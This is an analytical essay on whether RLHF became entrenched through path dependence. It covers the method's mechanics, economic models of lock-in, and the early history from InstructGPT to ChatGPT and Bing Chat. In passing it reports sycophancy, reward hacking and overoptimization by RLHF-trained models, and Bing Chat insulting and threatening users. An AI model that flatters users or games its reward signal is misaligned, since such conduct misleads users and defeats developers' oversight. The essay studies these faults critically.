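# Whether early adoption entrenched RLHF as the default alignment method

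## How RLHF works and what entrenchment would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method in early 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows written instructions, and released ChatGPT in November of that year. Within months RLHF was the usual way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It was also the usual method of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

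RLHF had known faults. A model trained on approval can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can also fall into reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the thing it stands for does not. RLHF spread anyway, and some suspect that an early lead may have kept it in place, as has been suspected of other technologies. That suspicion combines three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: that RLHF lasted, that it lasted because it came first, and that developers passed over something better. The first claim does not establish the other two, since a method can last for years simply because nothing beats it.

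### From example answers to a trained policy

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, so a model with no further training continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text that includes Jeb Bush, John McCain and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

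*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the post-training recipe that became standard. In the first stage, 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers by predicting them word by word.

Imitation requires someone who can produce a good answer, and it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the first problem with simulated robots. People couldn't demonstrate a backflip for a body with many joints and no human shape, but they could see which of two attempts looked more like one. The researchers showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip.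 The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and the system learned just as much from them.

The second step of the InstructGPT method applies the same idea to text. Labelers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. The model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

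The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal reward scores predict an even split in preferences. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

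Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the next update raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

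Only the differences between scores affect the Bradley–Terry formula's predictions. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing on its own. The formula also can't distinguish strong disagreement among labelers from a mild preference they all share. If 73 of 100 labelers strongly prefer one answer and the other 27 strongly prefer its rival, the best-fitting gap is about 1, the same as if all 100 mildly preferred the first answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats Bradley–Terry as a tractable approximation, not a claim that human values are a single number. It also warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the pairs may teach format and refusal but not subtle truthfulness.

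Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

The third step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges the answers at this stage. Lambert stresses that this differs greatly from textbook reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions in an environment that responds to each one and gives rewards by fixed rules. In RLHF, each episode is a single answer, which gets one overall score from a model that the developers trained themselves.

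That last feature is a weakness, because the reward model is only a rough copy of its judges. A policy that trains hard enough against it will find text that it overrates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, therefore added a cost for drifting away from the original model, and the cost became a standard part of the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

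The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from the imitation step. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer, averaged over the policy's answers. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain reply, the logarithm is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply has to score about 0.23 higher to offset the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model to raise its score, but past some point the answers get worse even as the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

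Developers can repeat the second and third steps, gathering new comparisons on the latest policy's answers. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept their agents from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, however, came from models trained only by imitation. Labelers still preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

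### One name, two meanings

RLHF, narrowly defined, is reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons of answers. More broadly, the term covers any training that uses human judgements of a model's outputs as its signal, whatever the algorithm. For a time, the term was used even more broadly. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 much of the interest in post-training centred on RLHF, which he describes in the current edition of his book as "just one piece" of post-training. He divides the field into imitation of examples, preference fine-tuning (where RLHF still dominates) and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

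Whether RLHF lasted can depend on which definition is used. A laboratory that trains the policy directly on human comparisons, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, still uses RLHF in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. If a laboratory instead has a language model make the comparisons, then fits a reward model to them and runs PPO, it keeps almost all of the 2022 pipeline, but neither definition strictly applies because humans no longer make the comparisons. Claims that "everyone still uses RLHF", or that nobody does, are therefore of little use unless they specify which parts are still in use. The narrow sense is better for tracking change, and the broad sense needs a label wherever it appears.

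### How an early lead can hold

Economists call an outcome path dependent when explaining it requires knowing the order of past events as well as present costs, tastes and technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents the best-known model of how this happens.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in an order an observer cannot predict. Each chooses the technology that benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more beneficial as more people adopt it, because people gain experience with it and improve it.

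| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| Adopter who prefers B | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters of each technology, and $r$ and $s$ give the value of one more of them. Natural preference means that $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and $b_S$ larger than $a_S$. An adopter who prefers B will take A anyway once

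$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

Suppose a natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The threshold for lock-in is then a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters, which exactly offsets a natural preference for B. Once A leads by 21, even people who would have chosen B at equal adoption choose A, as does everyone after them, so A's lead keeps growing.

Until then, A's lead follows a random walk, with equal chances of rising by one when an adopter who prefers A arrives and falling by one when an adopter who prefers B arrives. With these numbers, the lead takes an average of 441 adopters to reach a threshold, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If A gains a lead of 10 by luck, its chance rises to about 74%. Neither technology is better overall, so quality doesn't affect the result. Once the market has tipped, a small subsidy won't reverse it. When A is ahead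 by 100, even an adopter who naturally prefers B is better off by 40 choosing A, so a subsidy to B of less than 40 won't change anyone's choice.

Lock-in to a worse technology also requires that the technology that would become better start out behind. The economic historian Puffert reproduces a second example of Arthur's, in which all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 0.3. At equal adoption, B is better once each has more than 30 adopters. But the first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4, which makes A slightly better for the next adopter, and B never gets the adopters it needs to improve.

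By the same arithmetic, early adoption locks in a technology only if the benefit of joining earlier adopters can outweigh later adopters' natural preferences. Arthur allows that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption run out. In the worked example, if earlier adopters could never add more than 8 in total, nobody with a preference worth 10 would ever abandon it.

AI developers only partly fit Arthur's model. His adopters choose once, whereas a laboratory trains new models repeatedly, can combine methods, and can test a rival method on a small model before committing. These differences weaken lock-in. But Arthur also assumes that technologies are open to everyone and that nobody promotes them for gain, which is closer to true of a published training method than of most products. The closest parallel may be the case Arthur thought most common in practice, in which a technology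 suits the conditions when people adopt it, but those conditions change after users and their equipment have adapted to it. He gives the 1950s programming language FORTRAN as an example. The equivalent for RLHF would be that quick comparisons by paid labelers suited the chatbots of 2022, and developers kept relying on them after models began doing work that a labeler cannot judge at a glance.

### Harmless, unlucky or avoidable

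Even if an early lead kept RLHF in place, that would not mean anyone made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by the harm involved and by what people could have known.

First-degree path dependence is durable but harmless. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day for no particular reason and keeps doing so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice but could not have foreseen this, so it was the right choice given the information available. Third-degree path dependence is avoidable. People take a worse path, or stay on it, even though somebody knew or could have found out that a feasible alternative was better after counting the cost of adopting it.

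Each degree has a possible example in RLHF. Developers might all store training data as pairs of answers because OpenAI did, when another format would have worked equally well, which would be harmless. They might have built large labeling operations in 2022 and discovered two years later that a different signal worked better, which would be bad luck. The failure would be avoidable only if they had good reason at the time to expect the other signal to work better and could have afforded to switch.

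Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable entrenchment happens often, because it requires conditions that seldom hold together. At least one party has to know enough to see that the market is settling on the worse technology, yet fail to make money from that knowledge. If a rival technology will be better once it has users, its owner can pay early users to join and recover the money later. The adopters, for their part, must know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoff. Switching costs don't show that the market has made an error either, because staying with the existing technology is the correct decision when a change costs more than it gains.

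Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the videocassette. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time and was outselling Betamax within months. The format with the early lead lost to one that did what buyers wanted. The QWERTY keyboard, the most famous example of lock-in, has not held up well. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that, according to Puffert, found an advantage of two to six percent at most for the alternative Dvorak layout.

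This objection is strong for AI. The leading developers are few, rich and well informed, and they compete hard, so any of them that found a clearly better training method would have good reason to use it. But the argument assumes that the better method earns more money. If users enjoy flattery, a less sycophantic model may be better for them but less profitable for its maker, and developers would then have no profit motive to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis list missing markets and poor coordination among the possible causes of avoidable error, so their framework allows for such a case, but a claim that one has occurred would still need evidence.

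Defenders of path dependence answer that the dispute over avoidable error misses their point. Puffert argues that in the cases in the literature, people typically had imperfect foresight and no remedy was available at the time, but history still decided the outcome. The economist Paul David, who made the QWERTY case famous, went further and called the idea of third-degree path dependence incoherent. On Puffert's view, RLHF could have lasted because it came first, even if no one made an avoidable error, and that would be worth knowing.

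### Earlier arguments about AI research

Researchers had applied these ideas to AI before ChatGPT existed. Sara Hooker argued in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that a research idea's success depends on the available hardware, software and data as well as on its merits. The main ideas of deep learning, for instance, took decades to succeed, until researchers could run them on graphics chips developed for video games. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers into topics to try to measure whether research had narrowed as a result. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was narrower and more influential than academic work.

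Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how the narrowing could reinforce itself. Each time researchers build on the dominant approach, they add to its software and know-how, which makes the same choice easier next time. Their example is image recognition, where transformers, the network design behind most language models, overtook older convolutional networks. Part of the gain came from engineering improvements that were not specific to transformers, and convolutional networks became competitive again once researchers gave them some of the same improvements.

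These works concern deep learning as a whole, so they make it plausible that RLHF is entrenched but don't show that it is. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to learn whether a neglected approach would do better is to spend a similar amount of time and effort on it. Hardly anyone does that, so when an alternative to RLHF performs poorly, the cause may be the method itself or the lack of effort put into it.

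### Five layers that could be entrenched separately

RLHF is a bundle of choices, and developers can change one while keeping the rest. Five of them deserve separate treatment.

| Layer | In InstructGPT | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PPO against a reward model | Training directly on the comparisons |
| Source of judgement | Paid human labelers | Another model, or an automatic check |
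| Form of the signal | Preferences between answers, condensed into one score | Right or wrong, or marks on several criteria |
| Aim | Scoring well with a judge | Passing a test that nobody's opinion can change |
| Evaluation | Labelers' preferences on new prompts | Accuracy, or success at a task |

For every layer, long use is weak evidence of entrenchment. Stronger evidence would be a developer keeping a component after a fair comparison had favored a rival, or citing existing data, code or staff as the reason for not switching. New companies with no labeling contracts or old code have fewer past investments to preserve, so if they choose differently from established laboratories, past investments are probably keeping the established ones from switching. If they choose the same, the cause could be merit or shared tools that favor the same choice.

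The training algorithm should be the easiest layer to change, since it is mostly code. Entrenchment here would mean laboratories kept using PPO with a reward model after simpler algorithms had matched it at equal effort. Rapid switching between algorithms would be evidence against entrenchment.

Human labelers would appear entrenched as the source of judgement if developers kept buying human comparisons for tasks on which a model or a program gives labels at least as accurate. A growing share of machine-made labels would suggest that they are not entrenched. But if the judging model itself learned from human comparisons, the labelers' preferences would still influence the system.

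The form of the signal, a paired comparison, could outlast both. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that preference labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other models or automatic verifiers, so the paired format can take in new sources without changing the training code. That convenience may be a good reason to keep the format. Keeping it would start to look like entrenchment if developers had judges who could explain what was wrong with an answer but recorded only which answer won. Training that uses correctness or separate criteria, and never forms a pair, would be evidence against entrenchment.

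Entrenchment is harder to assess for the aim of scoring well with a judge. A developer could replace the algorithm, the labelers and the paired format and still train a model to look good to a human or automated judge. If sycophancy kept coming back after all those changes, this aim would be the first cause to suspect. But developers might keep the aim only because they have no alternative, which is not entrenchment. The quality of an essay or a piece of personal advice can only be tested by someone's judgement. To show entrenchment, one would have to name a workable alternative for such tasks. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, a large shift to training on those checks would show that developers abandon this aim when they can.

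Evaluation can help entrench the other layers. Ouyang and colleagues assessed InstructGPT mainly by asking labelers to rate its answers, so training and testing relied on the same kind of judgement. When a whole field compares models that way, methods that train for preference have an advantage, and a rival that makes answers more accurate but less pleasing appears to make models worse. Each developer that advertises its preference scores also makes it harder for the next one to leave them out, which is another form of the benefit from earlier adopters that Arthur described. It would be strong evidence of entrenchment if a developer dropped a training method because preference scores fell, even though other measures of quality rose. It would be evidence against entrenchment if a developer withdrew a model its users liked because other tests had found it untrustworthy.

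## Why companies adopted RLHF, and whether they would have done so anyway

The researchers who brought RLHF to language models worked on AI safety, and for several years they had no product to use it in. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on simulated robots, later recalled that most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgements. He wanted to change their minds because the more ambitious methods that interested him, such as having AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, also needed human judgements. He considered using a program to generate the feedback for the first experiment, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing.

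Applying RLHF to language took longer. In mid-2017 Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford tried it on an early language model, but the results looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, and the team finished its first language project in 2019. The project's summarizer was a partial failure because the labelers liked summaries that copied sentences straight from the source, so the model learned to copy. The researchers rated the results much lower than the labelers did.

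### The summarization study of 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its writer, and trained models to imitate the summaries. Contractors then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the summarizer against it with PPO and a KL penalty. They supervised the contractors closely, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking their judgements. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

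People compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size) 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all their feedback had been on Reddit posts.

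Some of the gain came from longer summaries, which labelers tended to prefer. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the models drifted to the longest length the task allowed. Adjusting for length cut the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score from 70% to 65% and removed about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

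The study also documented overoptimization two years before ChatGPT, so later adopters of the method could have read about it. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One overtrained model's summary of a man's question about taking up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later included profanity.

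The study's imitation-trained models had learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, and the researchers could not afford to buy an equivalent amount of high-quality human writing to use instead. The study therefore showed that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary users' summaries, but not whether it would also beat imitation of careful paid writers. That question became the central disagreement in 2023.

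### InstructGPT in the paper and on sale

A team under Ryan Lowe brought RLHF to OpenAI's paid service, which other companies used to access GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. An InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

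Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. In labelers' judgment, RLHF improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. It did make the model worse at some academic tests, but OpenAI's researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the process. They remarked that developers might not adopt an alignment technique that took away much of a model's ability.

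These figures are good reasons to modify GPT-3, but weaker evidence that the method had to be RLHF. A copy of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the labelers' answers ranked second, ahead of GPT-3 with worked examples, and its training took a twelfth of the computing that PPO did. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of academic language tasks. Each copy was trained on about a million examples, yet both did worse than the copy that had imitated the labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers attributed this partly to a mismatch of tasks, since customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and the academic collections concentrated on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification.

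The models OpenAI offered its customers differed from the one in the InstructGPT paper. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's January announcement that InstructGPT had become the default on its paid service, says in a footnote that the deployed versions used "a similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI explained the difference only in late 2022. It had trained those models, including text-davinci-002, to imitate human-written answers and model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, a step that used no reinforcement learning.

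Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had noticed that text-davinci-002 wasn't trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its writer's earlier claim that RLHF caused the model's odd behavior. The writer had discussed that behavior with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected to the explanation. So for most of 2022, RLHF's reputation rested partly on a model that OpenAI had trained another way. Still, text-davinci-002 may have learned from RLHF indirectly. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the top-rated answers used to train it came from "a mix of previously trained models", and some of those may have been RLHF models.

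### What else a company could have done in 2022

The simplest alternative to RLHF was to pay people to write good dialogues and train a model to imitate them. This needs no reward model and little specialist skill. But even when the dialogues are excellent, a model has difficulty matching them exactly.

Training on top-rated answers, as with text-davinci-002, partly solves that problem, because the model learns from answers that a model could produce. But this method wastes information, because it discards an answer rated 2 and an answer rated 6 alike, and never pushes the model away from the worse one.

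Rejection sampling, also called best-of-N, keeps the reward model but drops reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 answers scores on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8. Each additional answer improves the result less but takes about as much computation to generate. A developer can avoid generating extra answers for each user request by training the model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. This resembles how text-davinci-002 was trained, except that the reward model rates the answers instead of people.

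Google had not opened its chatbot LaMDA to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. LaMDA relied on classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. It drafted several replies, a classifier trained on people's ratings removed the unsafe ones, and the user received the highest-scoring reply that remained. DeepMind's Sparrow, from September 2022, combined RLHF with written rules. Raters compared Sparrow's answers and tried to trick it into breaking one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats. DeepMind trained one model on the comparisons and another to detect broken rules, and used both to reward Sparrow.

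All of these methods except pure imitation depend on people judging what a model has written. They are RLHF in the broad sense, or close relatives of it, and they differ mainly in how they use those judgements to train the model.

### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Safety researchers began to ask whether their own work had set off a commercial race. Early in 2023 Christiano defended his part in it, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the defense. (Others raised the separate complaint that RLHF hides problems instead of fixing them.)

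Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary people and made it easy to reach, and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. A version trained by imitation on good dialogues would, he thought, have had a very similar effect. He also thought somebody would have built RLHF anyway as models improved and it became more valuable. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano expected that he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

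Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially mainly because they said offensive or controversial things, and he argued that RLHF let developers steer a model away from such things much more precisely than writing example dialogues did. He also doubted that others were about to build it. GPT-3 had been public for a long time, yet no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded, had its own RLHF system. He did not count Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety.

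Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the size of ChatGPT's effect than on its cause. Habryka estimated the effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but said he could probably accept it after learning that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year.

In Arthur's model, RLHF won by historical accident only if a rival method was about as good and could have taken the early lead instead. Christiano thought a rival was about as good but denied that it could have taken the lead. Habryka came close to accepting that a rival could have led, but he did not think any was about as good. An argument that RLHF won by accident therefore has to combine Christiano's low estimate of its advantage with Habryka's doubt that anyone else would have built it, because neither man's full view supports that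 conclusion.

### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

OpenAI came close to running the relevant experiment in public. On November 28, 2022, it released text-davinci-003, a successor to text-davinci-002 that it had trained with PPO against a reward model. The data-labeling company Scale, which had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback and so had an interest in the result, compared the two models in Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

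| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 250 Yelp reviews, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| The same task, with no examples | Far lower | More than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 |
| Average length of a "one-sentence" summary | 23 words | 42 words |

With examples, the older model was slightly ahead, by 11 reviews out of 250. With only an instruction, the newer model was far better and about matched the older model's result with examples. The newer model also wrote poems that rhymed, which the older model mostly failed to do, and it was wordier throughout, as the Reddit summarizers had been.

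The older model could already do the sorting task if the user knew how to ask, which fits Christiano's view that the underlying ability came from elsewhere. But most people don't put four worked examples in a prompt, and a model that works without them has a much larger market, which fits Habryka's view. The comparison doesn't show that PPO caused the whole difference, because the two models may have differed in their data as well as their method. OpenAI told researchers that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time.

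OpenAI released text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT and had trained both with reinforcement learning, but only ChatGPT became a sensation. RLHF can't explain that difference, though the chat interface may explain part of it. Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it was worse at knowing its own limits and getting facts right.

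Schulman traced part of that gap to chat. Labelers had found it hard to say what it meant to complete a text helpfully, but they had a clear intuition of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Chat made their judgements easier and the model's behavior more consistent. Choosing chat therefore improved the feedback that RLHF learned from, which means the interface and the training method weren't the separate causes assumed in the dispute.

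Patel also asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to the underlying GPT-3.5 model could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning, but not with a single round of human-written examples. People would have had to edit the model's own answers, train it on the corrections and repeat, a process he described as looking "a bit more like RL". This is probably the best-informed public opinion on the question, though it is an estimate of something nobody tried. It supports Christiano only in part, because Schulman thought repeated correction might have sufficed but imitating human writing alone would not.

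### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and it soon insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, arguing that the chatbot was a strong model with the next best training after RLHF and still was not a viable product.

That argument depends on how Microsoft trained the model, which was only partly public. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described fine-tuning, automated tests and classifiers, but did not mention reinforcement learning.

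A commenter on LessWrong guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry and without OpenAI's feedback data, had skipped RLHF and trained the model on sample dialogues. The guess fits the timetable and Bird's description, but Microsoft's confirmation concerned only the base model. On March 1 Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, said that the latest update included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then, but it is unclear whether it had used RLHF on the February version.

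Even if the guess is right, Bing Chat differed from ChatGPT in other ways. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected many of the bad exchanges and raised the possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. Bing Chat also read live search results, which soon included articles about its own misbehavior. It went wrong most often in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by capping them at five turns.

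A more damaging objection to Habryka's case in the same debate is that Bing Chat sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Text-davinci-002 and early versions of LaMDA did not, although their developers had not trained them with RLHF. So if Microsoft did rely on imitation, it seems to have done it badly. Bing Chat is therefore weak evidence about what careful training without reinforcement learning could have achieved, though it is good evidence that a rushed job produces a bad chatbot.

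### Would anyone else have built it?

Habryka had asked for examples of RLHF teams that did not come out of Christiano's circle, but none of the first adopters qualifies. Anthropic trained its assistant with RLHF at about the same time as OpenAI trained InstructGPT, but Amodei and several colleagues had already worked on RLHF at OpenAI. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had moved there before it built Sparrow. In early 2023 these three laboratories were still almost the only large users of RLHF.

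The components, however, were more widely known. Stiennon and colleagues list earlier work on learning from human feedback in translation, dialogue and story writing. In 2019, an academic team led by Florian Böhm learned a reward function from people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summarizer. The OpenAI researchers took their KL penalty from a dialogue project led by Natasha Jaques. Their method for fitting a reward model came from older research on ranking search results. With so many of the parts in print by 2019, someone else would probably have combined them soon after language models became good enough to be worth correcting. OpenAI probably brought the combination forward by a year or two, though nobody can measure that.

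Larger companies adopted RLHF after ChatGPT, including Meta for the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Google for its Gemini models that December. The timing alone doesn't show whether they were copying a successful product or had learned from its success that the method worked. Many of Meta's researchers had at first preferred human-written examples and distrusted reinforcement learning as unstable, but they reported that its results and its savings in time and money changed their minds. Meta was a rich newcomer with no RLHF system of its own to protect, so its choice suggests that it adopted RLHF on merit. It also used rejection sampling alongside PPO, which indicates that this alternative to PPO was good enough to keep.

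Whether RLHF's adoption was a historical accident depends on which part of RLHF one means. The industry would probably have started training on people's judgements of a model's own answers anyway, since several routes led there and the alternatives that came closest to ChatGPT all did it. The use of PPO against a reward model is more likely to have been an accident. Training on top-rated answers already worked well enough for OpenAI to sell the resulting models, and RLHF got some of the credit for them. If OpenAI had described this commercial method as prominently as its research method, other companies might well have copied it first.

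None of this rules out entrenchment after 2023, once developers had built their work around the method, as programmers did with Arthur's FORTRAN.

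## Data, software and staff built around preference comparisons

A company adopting RLHF in 2022 had to recruit labelers, write guidelines for them and build software to train one model using another's scores. Later adopters could download much of this for free. In Arthur's model, such benefits lock a technology in only if they help it more than its rivals, so the more of an investment in RLHF that works equally well with other methods, the less it entrenches RLHF. In the earlier worked example, each adopter added 0.5 to the value of the chosen method, and lock-in required a lead of 20 adopters. If each adopter's data and code also add 0.4 to the value of the rival method, each adopter widens the gap by only 0.1, and lock-in requires a lead of 100.

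### Public preference data

Collecting human preference comparisons is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a labeling company at about $500,000, and says new teams often skip human data and use a model's judgements or somebody else's reward model. Teams can also avoid the cost by using public datasets.

Anthropic released one of the first preference datasets, HH-RLHF, in April 2022. Each of its roughly 160,000 records contains a conversation and two possible replies, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider its quality low because the replies came from a few weak models and the crowd-workers who compared them had little supervision. But its license allows commercial use, and researchers have kept using it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used about 796,000 pairs,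 115,396 of them from HH-RLHF.

The labels also work with methods other than RLHF. *Suan* (2026) used 50,000 of the HH-RLHF pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. HH-RLHF therefore favors methods that learn from pairs, but it doesn't favor PPO over DPO. A second dataset in *Suan*, PKU-SafeRLHF, marks each reply separately as safe or unsafe. DPO needs pairs, so the researchers matched safe replies with unsafe ones and labeled the safe ones as preferred. This is a small example of the paired format remaining in use without the algorithm that introduced it.

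Old datasets can also improve with use. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF's training data that found 3,873 flawed records, about 2% of the total. Many of the recorded choices looked reasonable alone but contradicted those in similar records, and filters that examined one record at a time missed over 99% of these. A model trained on the data with DPO got the confirmed contradictions wrong more often than chance throughout training. Anyone who trains on HH-RLHF can now remove the flawed records, whichever algorithm they use.

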